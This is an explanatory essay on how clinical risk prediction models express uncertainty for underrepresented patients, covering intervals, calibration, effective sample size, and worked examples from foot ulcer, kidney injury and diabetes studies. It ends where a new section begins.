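# Predictive uncertainty for underrepresented populations

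## What does it mean for a model to be uncertain about a patient?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes recorded facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results, and returns the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Developers fit the model to the records of earlier patients, called the training data. For example, QRISK3, which British doctors use in primary care, estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. Most such models return a single number, as Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*. That number does not show how much evidence supports it. This limitation matters most for people whose group hardly appears in the training data.

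A model gives two hypothetical patients, Anna and Beth, the same 20% risk of developing heart disease within ten years. The training data contain 5,000 women who match Anna on every feature the model uses, and 1,000 of them developed heart disease. Only 20 women match Beth, and 4 of them developed it. If one more of those 20 had developed it, Beth's estimate would be 25%, whereas one more case among the 5,000 would raise Anna's by only 0.02 percentage points. Anna's estimate is therefore close to a measured rate for women like her, but Beth's is a best guess, because 4 cases in 20 could easily have come from a population where the true rate is 10% or 35%.

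### Risk, and two ways of being unsure

Unlike her height, Beth's risk of heart disease describes a group she belongs to. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's estimated risk as the probability of the event among people with the same predictor values. Beth belongs to many such groups, such as women of 58, women of 58 who smoke, and women of 58 who smoke and whose mother had a heart attack. Each group has its own frequency of heart disease, and none is objectively the right one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. So "true risk" here means the frequency of the outcome among all people with the same recorded features, including the many who are not in the training data.

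Even someone who knew that frequency exactly couldn't tell Anna whether she will be one of the 20 in 100 who fall ill, because people with the same recorded features have different outcomes. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and there is plenty of it for both Anna and Beth. For Beth, nobody knows whether 20% is even the right figure for women like her. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned and which more or better data could reduce.

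*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a standard survey, compares predicting a coin toss with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may put 50% on each answer in both cases, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which features people choose to record. Suppose a new blood test separates most of the women like Anna who will fall ill from those who won't. Recording its result removes part of the aleatoric uncertainty, because the women no longer share the same recorded features. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman also point out that a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible combinations, so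 if the 5,000 women like Anna were spread evenly over them, each combination would have about five women. Anna's prediction would then be far more personal, but it would be less well supported by data than Beth's was, unless the model could carry over what it learns from one combination to the next.

"More data could reduce it" also needs to specify which data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a simple construction to prove that some epistemic uncertainty never shrinks, no matter how many more records of the existing kind are collected. A medical analogue would be a gene variant that Beth carries but no training patient does. The variant might double her risk or do nothing, and the other patients' records are equally compatible with both. A million more records from people without the variant wouldn't help determine which is true, but records from carriers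 would. In Young's terms, whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how data are collected, and for patients like Beth the usual way may be the problem.

### Intervals, prediction sets and coverage

The most common way to show epistemic uncertainty is an uncertainty interval, a range of risks that the data leave plausible for a person. With a standard method for proportions, the 95% interval for Anna runs from about 19% to 21%. For Beth it runs from about 8% to 42%. If a clinic offers a preventive drug to everyone whose risk exceeds 10%, Anna's whole interval lies above the line, while Beth's reaches below it. (How fast an interval narrows as records accumulate is a matter of formulas that come later.)

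Those figures treat Beth's twenty matches as the only evidence about her, but real models usually also draw on women who resemble her in some respects. One principled method for this is partial pooling, which estimates a small group's pattern from its own data and other groups' data together, weighted by how informative each is. *Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) offers a measure of the result that a patient could follow, the number of people exactly like Beth one would have to observe directly to estimate her risk as precisely as the model does. That number may well exceed twenty if other women's patterns apply to Beth. But it holds only "given that the model is correct", and whether those patterns apply to her is often in doubt.

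For more complicated models, developers often use the bootstrap. They draw a new training set at random from the old one, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all, refit the model, and record Beth's predicted risk. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded risks form her interval. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) use this procedure in *Second opinion needed* to show that two heart disease patients with fairly similar average risks can have quite different spreads around those averages.

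Barreñada and colleagues split epistemic uncertainty into three parts, and an interval like this one usually captures only estimation uncertainty, which arises because a different sample of patients would have produced a different fit. It leaves out model uncertainty, which arises because developers could reasonably have chosen other predictors or another type of model. It also leaves out applicability uncertainty, which arises because hospitals measure things differently and treat different populations. If all twenty women like Beth came from one unusual hospital, the interval of 8% to 42% is too narrow, and nothing in the calculation will show that.

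A prediction set lists possible outcomes instead of estimating the risk, and it includes more outcomes when the model is less sure. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set, or an interval, contains the true answer. Suppose a clinic wants coverage of at least 75%. For Anna, listing only "no heart disease" is enough, because that answer is right for about 80% of women like her. For Beth, whose true risk could be as high as 42%, the same list might be right for only 58%. A cautious method would therefore list both "heart disease" and "no heart disease" for Beth.

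Not every method is cautious in this way. Conformal prediction, a popular technique, builds its sets by checking predictions against patients whose outcomes are already known. Its simplest form uses only the predicted probability, so Anna and Beth, with 20% each, get identical sets. It also guarantees only marginal coverage, which is an average over all patients. Kompa and colleagues distinguish this from conditional coverage, which would hold for patients with particular features and which no method can guarantee in general. Coverage of 90% over everyone can mean 91% in the majority and 41% in a group that makes up 2% of patients.

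### Calibration, overall and inside a group

To show that a model's probabilities are trustworthy, developers usually turn to calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should have the outcome. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) rank several versions of calibration by strictness in *Calibration*. The loosest compares the average predicted risk with the overall rate of disease. A stricter one, which matches the definition above, checks the agreement at each level of predicted risk. The strictest requires agreement for every possible combination of features, a goal they call "utopic".

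Within-group calibration, a requirement of intermediate strictness, means that a model is calibrated inside each group separately and not only over the whole population. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) treat it as a condition of fairness because they hold that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. If a score of 20% corresponds to a 20% risk in one group and a 40% risk in another, a doctor who learns of this has good reason to interpret the score differently depending on the patient's group.

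Overall calibration does very little to ensure this for a small group. Suppose a model assigns each of 10,000 patients a 20% risk, and 200 of them belong to Beth's group.

| | Patients with a predicted risk of 20% | Developed heart disease | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 1,920 | 19.6% |
| Beth's group | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All patients | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |

The overall prediction in the bottom row matches the observed frequency exactly, even though the model understates the risk in Beth's group by half. A slight overstatement for everyone else, too small to notice, makes up the difference. Even a far higher rate of illness in Beth's group would barely change the total. If exactly 20% of the majority fell ill, along with all 200 patients in Beth's group, the overall frequency would rise only to 21.6%.

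A developer can check calibration separately in each group, but this takes many patients, so the check is often least informative for the small groups where it is most needed. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. In a group where 20% develop the disease, that takes 1,000 people. If the group makes up 2% of patients, the evaluation needs 50,000 patients.

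### A calibrated probability can rest on thin evidence

Even if the model passes and is calibrated within Beth's group as well, Beth's 20% is still not as good as Anna's.

Suppose Beth's group consists of a hundred rare types of patient, each with twenty training records, and the model predicts a 20% risk for all of them. The true risk is 10% for half of the types and 30% for the other half. Across the group, the errors cancel and one patient in five falls ill, so within-group calibration holds. But the prediction for Beth is ten percentage points too high or too low. This is epistemic uncertainty by the definition above, because more records of each type would separate the 10% types from the 30% types, but the calibration check doesn't show that those records are needed.

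Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with X-rays in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. In their example, a model gives a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The scans with that score might all be truly ambiguous, or half might clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. The 50% is calibrated either way, because ordinary calibration measures only the total uncertainty, not its source. A second, independent doctor's opinion on each scan would distinguish the two cases, because two doctors disagree about half the time on ambiguous scans and always agree on clear ones. This method doesn't work for heart disease, because Beth will live through the next ten years only once and we can't observe a second, independent outcome.

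A model can be calibrated without telling patients apart. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) observes that a model which gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless. A model can also give a precise estimate that is wrong for a particular group. With 50,000 training records from a specialist hospital, it can put a very narrow interval around a risk of 20%, even if similar patients at a local clinic fall ill half as often. The interval is narrow because the model has many records, but none of them come from the clinic's patients. This is false confidence, which means that the stated uncertainty is too small for the errors the model makes on a person or group.

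The difference in uncertainty between Anna and Beth matters at the bedside when the doctor doesn't have to decide today whether to treat. If she did, and 20% were the best available estimate for both women, the same choice would seem best for both, an argument that Hüllermeier and Waegeman report as common among Bayesian statisticians. But often she can order another test, ask a specialist, wait a few months, or set the model aside for this patient. Abstention builds that last option into the system by withholding a prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and leaving the case to a person or another test. More evidence about the risk of similar women would change almost nothing for Anna but could change Beth's treatment, and the 20% estimate alone doesn't show this difference.

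### What "underrepresented" can mean

In the simplest sense, a group is underrepresented when the training data includes too few of its members for a model to learn its patterns as well as those of other groups. A group that makes up a small percentage of the data may still have enough members. Two percent of a million patients is twenty thousand people, while two percent of a thousand is only twenty.

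People also use "underrepresented" for groups with poorer records. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief et al., 2025) lists missing values and inconsistent documentation between institutions among the sources of uncertainty in electronic health records. A group that sees a doctor less often may have many members in the data but still have blank fields where others have ten years of blood tests. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) separates the error that comes from having a limited sample, called variance, from the error that even the best possible model would make with the available variables, called noise. Adding patients with the same blank fields can reduce the variance, but reducing the noise requires better or additional measurements. In the terms used above, poor records leave a group with more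 aleatoric uncertainty, although better record-keeping could remove some of it.

Patients can also have a rare combination of predictor values, which is how Riley and colleagues describe inadequately represented patients. Such a person need not belong to any group that a fairness audit would name. A 35-year-old man from the majority population with very high blood pressure and a rare kidney disease may have fewer counterparts in the training data than a typical member of a small ethnic minority. The minority patient's features may be ordinary, and the model may serve her well as long as those features relate to the disease in her group as they do in others. Group membership is therefore an imperfect guide to who is in Beth's position.

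Two questions remain. Should a model report more uncertainty about Beth than about Anna because its training data contain so few people like Beth? And when a model reports equal confidence for both without enough evidence to justify it, what causes this, and how can people prevent it?

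## When does having little data on a group make predictions for it less certain?

A hospital wants to estimate the risk of a complication after an operation from the records of 1,020 earlier patients. The complication occurred in 200 of the 1,000 majority-group patients and 8 of the 20 minority-group patients. A new patient from the minority group asks what her risk is and how sure the hospital can be.

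One analyst uses only the minority's own records. She starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, and updates it with 8 complications in 20 patients. The result is a beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions, with parameters 9 (the 8 patients with the complication, plus 1 from the prior) and 13 (the 12 without it, plus 1 from the prior). Li, Jalal and Heath (2025), in *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size in Gaussian Approximation*, read such parameters as counts of successes and failures, so this curve carries the information of 22 observations, 20 from patients and 2 from the prior. Its middle 95% runs from about 22% to 62%.

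A second analyst ignores the group labels and counts 208 complications in 1,020 patients. The same method gives everyone, including the new patient, an interval of about 0.18 to 0.23, an eighth as wide as the first analyst's.

Both analysts did the arithmetic correctly. The second interval is correct for the new patient if minority patients have the same risk as everyone else, but the records give some reason to doubt that. If the minority's true rate were 20%, 8 or more complications in 20 patients would occur only about 3% of the time. But a hospital that checked thirty small groups should expect about one such result by chance.

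Now suppose the hospital obtains records of 99,000 more majority patients, who also have complications 20% of the time. The first analyst's interval for the minority patient doesn't change. The second analyst's interval shrinks tenfold, to between 0.198 and 0.203, even though the hospital has no new data on her group.

### Where the width comes from

Clinical models usually combine several features, most often with logistic regression. This method calculates a patient's log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk. A risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a risk of 20% has log-odds of about −1.39. The model multiplies each of the patient's features by a coefficient and adds up the results. The sum is x′β, where x is the list of features, with a 1 in front for the baseline, and β is the list of coefficients.

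The coefficients are estimates, and the matrix V records how much each would vary from one sample of patients to another and how they would vary together. The variance of the patient's predicted log-odds is then x′Vx. For large samples, V is the inverse of a quantity called the Fisher information, which measures how much the data reveal about the coefficients. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, split this quantity into the number of participants, n, and the average information per participant, I. That gives

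variance of the predicted log-odds = x′(nI)⁻¹x

I is the average of p(1 − p)xx′ over all participants. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the predicted log-odds, and the last step converts both ends back into risks.

Because of the n in the formula, four times as much data of the same kind roughly halves the width of an interval. The other terms explain why patients in the same study get intervals of different widths. A feature that few participants have adds little to the average information matrix I. When the matrix is inverted, that small amount of information becomes a large variance for the feature's coefficient, which affects only patients whose x has a nonzero entry for the feature. Rare combinations of features can widen intervals in the same way, even if each feature is fairly common by itself.

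When the model for the hospital's data has only a yes-or-no feature for group membership, the variance for each group simplifies to one divided by the number of its patients with the complication, plus one divided by the number without it. For the minority, that is 1/8 + 1/12, or 0.208. For the majority, it is 1/200 + 1/800, or 0.006, which is 33 times smaller. The minority's interval is 0.21 to 0.62, almost the same as with the uniform prior, and the majority's thousand records do not affect it. Without the group feature, the variance is 1/208 + 1/812 for everybody, and the interval is again 0.18 to 0.23.

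### How many patients stand behind a prediction

Variances of log-odds mean little to most patients, so Thomassen and colleagues convert them into an effective sample size. The proportion of complications among n* identical patients has a variance of p(1 − p)/n*. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's prediction and solving for n* gives

n* = 1 / [p(1 − p) × x′(nI)⁻¹x]

For the new minority patient, n* is 20 if the model includes group membership and 1,020 if it doesn't. A doctor who applied the method correctly to the second model could tell her that the estimate is based on 1,020 patients like her. The method treats patients as alike if they have the same values on the model's features, and the second model has no features, so all 1,020 patients count as like her.

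Adding one more feature shows how much that choice matters. Suppose half of the majority patients smoke, along with 4 of the 20 minority patients, and the new patient smokes too. For linear regression, the effective sample size depends only on the features, not on who had the complication, so it is simple to calculate.

| What the model allows for | Effective sample size for a minority smoker |
|---|---|
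| Smoking matters, group doesn't | 504 |
| Both matter, and smoking has the same effect in both groups | 19 |
| Smoking may have a different effect in each group | 4 |

The model in the middle row learns the effect of smoking almost entirely from the majority and applies it to the minority. This is sensible if smoking harms both groups equally, and it multiplies the effective sample by nearly five. Barreñada and colleagues suggest requiring an effective sample of at least 10 for each prediction. The model in the last row doesn't meet that standard for this patient, but a developer could meet it by switching to either of the other two models, without collecting more data. However, Thomassen and colleagues themselves doubt whether one can compare effective sample sizes between different models.

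Thomassen and colleagues give an example using 1,214 people who had a heart attack, 28 of whom were in shock when they reached hospital. Shock greatly raises the risk of dying within 30 days. When they added shock to a model that had used only age, the effective sample size rose slightly for most patients without shock and fell "dramatically" for those with it, to between 22 and 56. The predictions for patients in shock became much less certain but probably moved closer to the truth, which Thomassen and colleagues describe as a trade-off between bias and variance. They also call it a paradox that the patients who could gain most from a personalised prediction usually get the least certain one.

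Even in a large study, some patients can have a small effective sample. Among 23,034 American heart attack patients, five had an effective sample below 30 in a model with 7 predictors, and sixteen did in a model with 15.

The measure can mislead when the predicted risk is near 0% or 100%. In logistic regression, n* grows without limit as the risk approaches either extreme, and some of the younger patients in the heart attack data had effective samples larger than the study's actual sample. So a patient unlike anyone in the data can have a very high n* if the model extrapolates far enough to put her risk near zero.

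### Foot ulcers: rare profiles need far more data

Riley and colleagues designed their formula for planning, so that researchers can work out how wide the intervals will be before they recruit anyone. Their first example is a published model that predicts whether a person with diabetes will develop a foot ulcer within two years. It uses three yes-or-no features: whether the person can't feel a thin filament pressed against the foot, whether a foot pulse is missing, and whether the person has had an ulcer or an amputation before. The equation is

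log-odds = −3.81 + 1.11 (no feeling) + 0.70 (missing pulse) + 1.95 (earlier ulcer or amputation)

Under an earlier set of rules by some of the same researchers, such a study needs at least 453 participants, of whom about 27 would develop an ulcer. Those rules are meant to give a good estimate of the overall risk and coefficients that don't overfit. With 453 participants, the 95% intervals would have an average width of 0.08, but the widths would range from 0.03 to 0.42. The table shows this spread with three of the eight possible profiles. The intervals in its first and last rows come from putting the published figures into the formula.

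| Profile | Share of people | Expected number among 453 | Risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 56.3% | 255 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| All three | 2.1% | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 to 0.70 |
| Missing pulse and earlier ulcer or amputation, but normal feeling | 1.2% | 5 | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.48 |

By Riley and colleagues' own figures, the profile in the last row is rarer than the one with a risk of 0.49, which they describe as the least common. The rarer profile also has a larger variance in log-odds, about 0.30 compared with 0.20, but its interval is slightly narrower because a given spread in log-odds covers fewer percentage points at a risk of 24% than at one near 50%. The width of an interval therefore depends on the predicted risk as well as on how rare the profile is.

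The study would need 9,126 participants, twenty times the minimum, to narrow every profile's interval to 0.1 or less. Nearly all the extra participants would belong to profiles whose intervals were already narrower than the widest ones.

Riley and colleagues judge that fewer than 9,126 participants can be enough, depending on the decision the model will inform. The foot ulcer model's developers suggested preventive treatment for anyone with a risk above about 6%, and a person whose interval runs from 0.28 to 0.70 would get the treatment at either end of it. Riley and colleagues think 453 participants are probably enough for that decision. If the treatment were expensive or had serious side effects, and the threshold were 20%, the choice would be less clear for more people. They calculate that 1,224 participants would then give a reasonably narrow interval to people with a risk of 13%. With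 the smaller study, the interval for people with the rarest profile would still be too wide for that threshold, since it runs from 0.10 to 0.48 and includes both risks that clearly favor treatment and risks that clearly don't.

### Kidney injury: the same patients with and without ethnicity

The second example concerns ethnicity directly. Riley and colleagues considered a model with nine predictors, including age, sex, blood pressure and creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys remove). They used the records of 20,413 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, 17% of whom developed acute kidney injury. About 72% of the patients were White and 2% were Asian. A random sample of 511 patients, the minimum under the earlier rules, would include about 370 White patients and 13 Asian patients.

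When the model leaves out ethnicity, the intervals have a mean width of 0.17 for both White and Asian patients, even though the data include fewer Asian patients. The formula uses only a patient's age and blood results, and Asian patients' values for these are evidently common enough in the data as a whole that their intervals are no wider.

Riley and colleagues then added ethnicity to the model. The five extra coefficients raise the recommended minimum to 795 patients. The last column below gives the average probability that the model would put a patient on the wrong side of a 10% risk threshold.

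| Ethnicity | Expected number among 795 | Mean interval width | Probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 575 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Unknown | 87 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Black | 62 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Hispanic | 28 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Other | 23 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Asian | 20 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Riley and colleagues summarise the uncertainty as about twice as high for Asian patients as for White patients. The misclassification figures fit that summary, but the intervals are nearly three times as wide for Asian patients. The larger sample reduced the mean interval width for White patients from 0.17 to 0.13, but the mean width for Asian patients doubled, even though the study now had more of them. The average over all patients is still 0.17, so a developer who looked only at that number would see no change.

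These are expected widths, calculated before anyone fits a model. Riley and colleagues had to assume how strongly each predictor affects the risk, and they gave every other ethnic group a higher risk than White patients. Part of the extra width comes from that assumption, because it moves those patients closer to the middle of the risk scale. But the overall pattern follows from the formula and would appear with other plausible numbers.

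Predictions for a minority group are not always much less certain. The second part of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, which covers outcomes that occur over time, looks at the return of breast cancer within five years. Women before menopause made up 26% of the data, and the model included menopausal status. In a study of 920 women, their intervals would have an average width of 0.14, against 0.13 for women after menopause. About 240 of the 920 would be women before menopause, which is enough to keep the gap small. Riley and colleagues likewise expect a much smaller gap between ethnic groups when all 20,413 intensive-care patients are included, since the 2% who are Asian still number 508.

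More data narrows only the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The third part of *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* predicts lung capacity in 654 children from their age, height and sex. The interval for the average lung capacity of children with a given age, height and sex is about 0.12 litres wide. The interval for an individual child's measured lung capacity is 1.63 litres wide, and would still be that wide with data on a hundred million children, because nearly all of its width is aleatoric.

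### What leaving the group out assumes

The kidney example shows that having little data on a group widens the uncertainty only for differences the model allows for. If the model doesn't include group membership, it assumes that two patients with the same recorded features have the same risk, whatever their group. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong, so having little data on the group doesn't by itself widen the interval.

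The hospital's pooled data include 208 complications among 1,020 patients, 20 of whom belong to the minority. If the group labels are missing, those 20 patients could account for none of the complications or as many as 20, so the minority's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The interval of 0.18 to 0.23 depends entirely on assuming that the groups are alike.

Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy (2025) carry out this calculation for diabetes in *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification*. In an American survey with 25,500 Asian respondents, about 9% had diabetes. A doctor who knew only this figure and the size of each subgroup could conclude only that the rate among Chinese Americans was between 0% and 39%, because Chinese respondents were 23% of the total and might account for all the cases. The upper limit is 45% for Filipino Americans and 41% for Asian Indians. The survey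 did record the subgroups, and the actual rates were 6% for Chinese, 10% for Filipino and 11% for Asian Indian respondents. The pooled figure was a tolerable guess for all three, but the pooled data alone could not have shown that. A larger survey that recorded only the broad label "Asian" wouldn't have narrowed these limits, which illustrates Young's point that reducing some uncertainty requires a different kind of record.

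Sometimes the pooled figure is a bad guess for a particular group. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used data on about 18,000 American adults to predict diabetes from age and body mass index. Among all people with a predicted risk of 1%, about 1% had diabetes, but among Asian patients with that prediction, about 2% did. Current guidelines suggest screening above a risk of 1.5%, so some of these patients should be screened but wouldn't be if doctors followed the model. Adding race and ethnicity to the model solved the problem, but adding family history, waist size, income and several other features didn't.

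Coots and colleagues report no intervals, but the formula gives an idea of what they would look like. With 18,000 people and three coefficients, a typical effective sample is around 6,000, and a 1% risk estimated from 6,000 people has an interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.3%. For the Asian patients, the true figure lies well outside it. This is false confidence, and it arises from simple arithmetic in a model with only two predictors. (The practical harm was limited in this case, because 84% of Asian patients would get the same screening advice from either model.)

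An interval from a single model does not reflect uncertainty about the many choices behind that model, including the choice to leave out ethnicity. Barreñada and colleagues measured how much such choices can matter by training 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk for each of three sample sizes and applying them to the same 100 patients. When only the training sample varied, the range of a patient's risk estimates averaged 0.22 with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. When they also varied the type of model, the way of measuring tumours and the hospital that supplied the data, the average range with 10,000 training patients was 0.39. All the models used the same six predictors, so these ranges do not include any effect of adding or dropping a predictor.

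### Can developers tell whether the group matters?

Leaving the group out does no harm if its members follow the same pattern as everyone else. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with neural networks, which learn their own internal features from images or text. The researchers took partly trained networks and trained them further on eleven versions of each dataset, varying a group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total the same. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the extra training included only older patients or none. On photographs of skin lesions, accuracy for images from one source fell by almost 10% when the extra training included no images from that source.

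Alloula and colleagues found that a group's share of the data mattered more when the network's internal features already separated that group from the others. Neither the group's share of the earlier data nor the network's initial accuracy on the group reliably predicted this. Their experiments measured accuracy rather than the networks' uncertainty estimates, and the earlier training data usually included some members of each group. Still, the results support the idea that data from other people can make predictions for a small group accurate, and that one can't tell from the group's size whether this will happen.

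Adding the group to the model can also make predictions for its members less accurate. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) compares equations that predict lung function with and without race. For Asian participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, adding race to an equation that used height reduced the average error by 48%. When the same equations were applied to an American survey, adding race increased the error for Asian participants by 2%, and by 19% in a version that also included immigration status. One possible reason is that "Asian" refers to different mixtures of people in the two countries. The interval for a group's coefficient does not include this kind of applicability uncertainty.

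Small groups also make it hard to test whether adding group membership to a model improves predictions for each group. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) added age group and race to a model that predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. The share of wrong predictions fell by 0.3 percentage points overall and by 0.6 points for White patients over 45, but rose by 2.2 points for the 696 non-White patients aged 18 to 45 in the test data.

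Cornelis and colleagues prove that a dataset of this size is too small to show whether the apparent harm to the smallest group is real. They asked whether any statistical test could reliably distinguish a benefit of at least 0.2 percentage points for every group from no benefit for at least one group. In the worst case, every possible test has an error probability above 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. By their formula, reducing this lower bound to 25% with four equal groups would take about 400,000 people in each group. Even for a benefit of two percentage points, it would take about 4,000 in each.

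Cornelis and colleagues expect a practitioner in this position to keep the model without age and race. Younger non-White patients would then get intervals calculated as if their group didn't differ from the others, although nobody had been able to show that it doesn't.

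## Should a model be less certain about underrepresented patients?

The case for reporting more uncertainty about some patients than about others has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A prediction should come with as much stated uncertainty as the evidence behind it warrants.
2. The evidence about some patients is thinner than the evidence about others.
3. So predictions for those patients should come with more stated uncertainty.

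Few people would deny that the evidence is thinner for some patients, as in the kidney and foot ulcer calculations. People mostly disagree about whether a prediction needs a statement of uncertainty at all.

Riley and colleagues argue in the *BMJ* that the uncertainty around a patient's predicted risk matters. One of their examples is CRASH, an online tool for patients with traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 48% to 69%. A doctor can see that the risk is high anywhere in that range. If the interval ran from 8% to 89%, she might decide that the model is of little use for this patient. IMPACT, another tool for the same kind of injury, gives no interval, so its users can't tell how precise its estimate is for a given patient.

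Riley and colleagues give five reasons for presenting the uncertainty. It gives a fuller picture than a single number. It helps doctors and health organisations decide whether to rely on a model and when to look for more information. Journal editors, regulators and guideline writers can use it to judge the model's quality. It can show that a model that works well overall is unreliable for a minority group. It also helps doctors answer patients, who sometimes ask how sure they are.

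The researchers also consulted patients. Groups advising STANDING Together, an initiative on diversity in health data, said they would generally want to know how uncertain predictions about them were. A member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, remembered a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and now wonders how reliable that figure could have been. This person thought that knowing the interval might have changed the treatment and would at least have left the family better informed. These were consultations rather than surveys, and people who volunteer for them may want more information than most patients do.

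How uncertain a model should be also depends on the choices made in building it, not just the number of patients in its training data. In the ovarian cancer experiment by Barreñada and colleagues, these choices affected decisions as well as risk estimates. When models were trained on different samples of 10,000 patients, an average of 1% disagreed with the majority about whether to recommend surgery. When the other choices varied too, the average was 11%.

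### Is the best single number enough?

One objection is that a doctor has to make a decision, and the best available estimate of the risk is all she needs to make it. If she tells a patient that 70 of 100 people like him will be alive in five years and 30 won't, she has already told him that his future is uncertain. Riley and colleagues cite Michael Kattan and Thomas Gerds, who have both written on medical prediction, for the view that an interval around the 30 is often an unnecessary complication. (Some years earlier, Gerds (2010), in *Confidence scores for prediction models*, had proposed giving each patient a score for how stable the prediction is, and suggested that patients might find it useful.)

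Decision theory supports the objection under certain conditions. Suppose that treating a patient who would otherwise fall ill brings a benefit B, and treating one who would have stayed well does a harm H. If the patient's risk is p, the expected gain from treatment is

pB − (1 − p)H

A doctor who is unsure of p can average this gain over all the plausible values. Because the formula contains no squares or other powers of p, the average depends only on the mean of those values, not their spread. She should treat whenever the mean risk exceeds H/(B + H), so the same choice would be best for Anna and Beth if both had a mean risk of 20%. A threshold of 2%, for instance, means that the benefit is worth 49 times the harm.

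This reasoning requires the single number to be the mean of the plausible risks, but most models don't calculate that mean. They put the patient's features into one fitted equation, without accounting for the uncertainty in its coefficients. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted equation gives 0.051, so he would choose the biopsy. But when they refitted the model to bootstrap samples, the mean of his predicted risks was 0.047, which would lead him to decline it.

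Little is at stake in this example because both estimates are so close to the threshold. If the mean is right, 1,000 biopsies on such men would find 47 cancers, and the harm from the 953 unnecessary biopsies would equal the benefit of finding about 50 cancers. Averaging can also raise an estimate. If the man's log-odds were equally likely to be one unit above or one unit below the equation's value, his risk would be 0.127 or 0.019, and the mean would be 0.073, higher than the original estimate. The mean fell in Riley and colleagues' example because most of the refitted models gave him a lower risk than the original did. They regard the mean as more accurate, but a statistician could take the drop as a sign that refitting biases the estimate downwards. The standard correction for such a bias would raise his risk to about 0.055.

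Still, the example shows that a developer may need to calculate the uncertainty just to find the best single number. This matters more for patients with little data, since a wider spread can move the mean further. But the effect can be small. For the rarest profile in the foot ulcer study, averaging over the uncertainty in the log-odds would raise the predicted risk only from 0.24 to about 0.25.

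A second condition matters more in practice. The formula compares treating now with not treating now, but a doctor can often find out more first. Suppose a drug is worth giving when a patient's risk is above 15%. Anna's risk is very close to 20%, while Beth's is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Without more information, both should take the drug. But a test that revealed Beth's true risk would let her avoid the drug if that risk was 10%. By the same arithmetic as for the biopsies, testing 1,000 women like Beth would gain the equivalent of about 29 successful treatments, minus the cost of the tests. Testing women like Anna would gain almost nothing.

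Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, calculate this kind of gain for whole models. They call it the expected value of perfect information, the average benefit lost when doctors use a model's estimates instead of the correct risks. In their example, doctors use a model trained on 1,000 heart attack patients to choose aggressive treatment for anyone whose risk of dying within 30 days exceeds 2%. Compared with the best policy that uses no model, the model adds a net benefit of 0.0006 per patient, and the correct risks would add 0.0011. Across 10,000 patients, the difference is equivalent to correctly treating about five more people who would otherwise die. The loss shrinks as the training sample grows. It is an average over all patients, but developers could calculate it for each group to see where more data would help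 most.

Barreñada and colleagues also defend single estimates, arguing that a model is worth using if it improves decisions across the population, even when its estimates for individuals are unreliable. They think we may have to accept that two equally useful models can give the same person opposite advice. However, as with calibration, a good average over the population can hide harm to a small group. Even Barreñada and colleagues want doctors to acknowledge the uncertainty when they discuss treatment with patients.

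### The patient's evidence and the group's label

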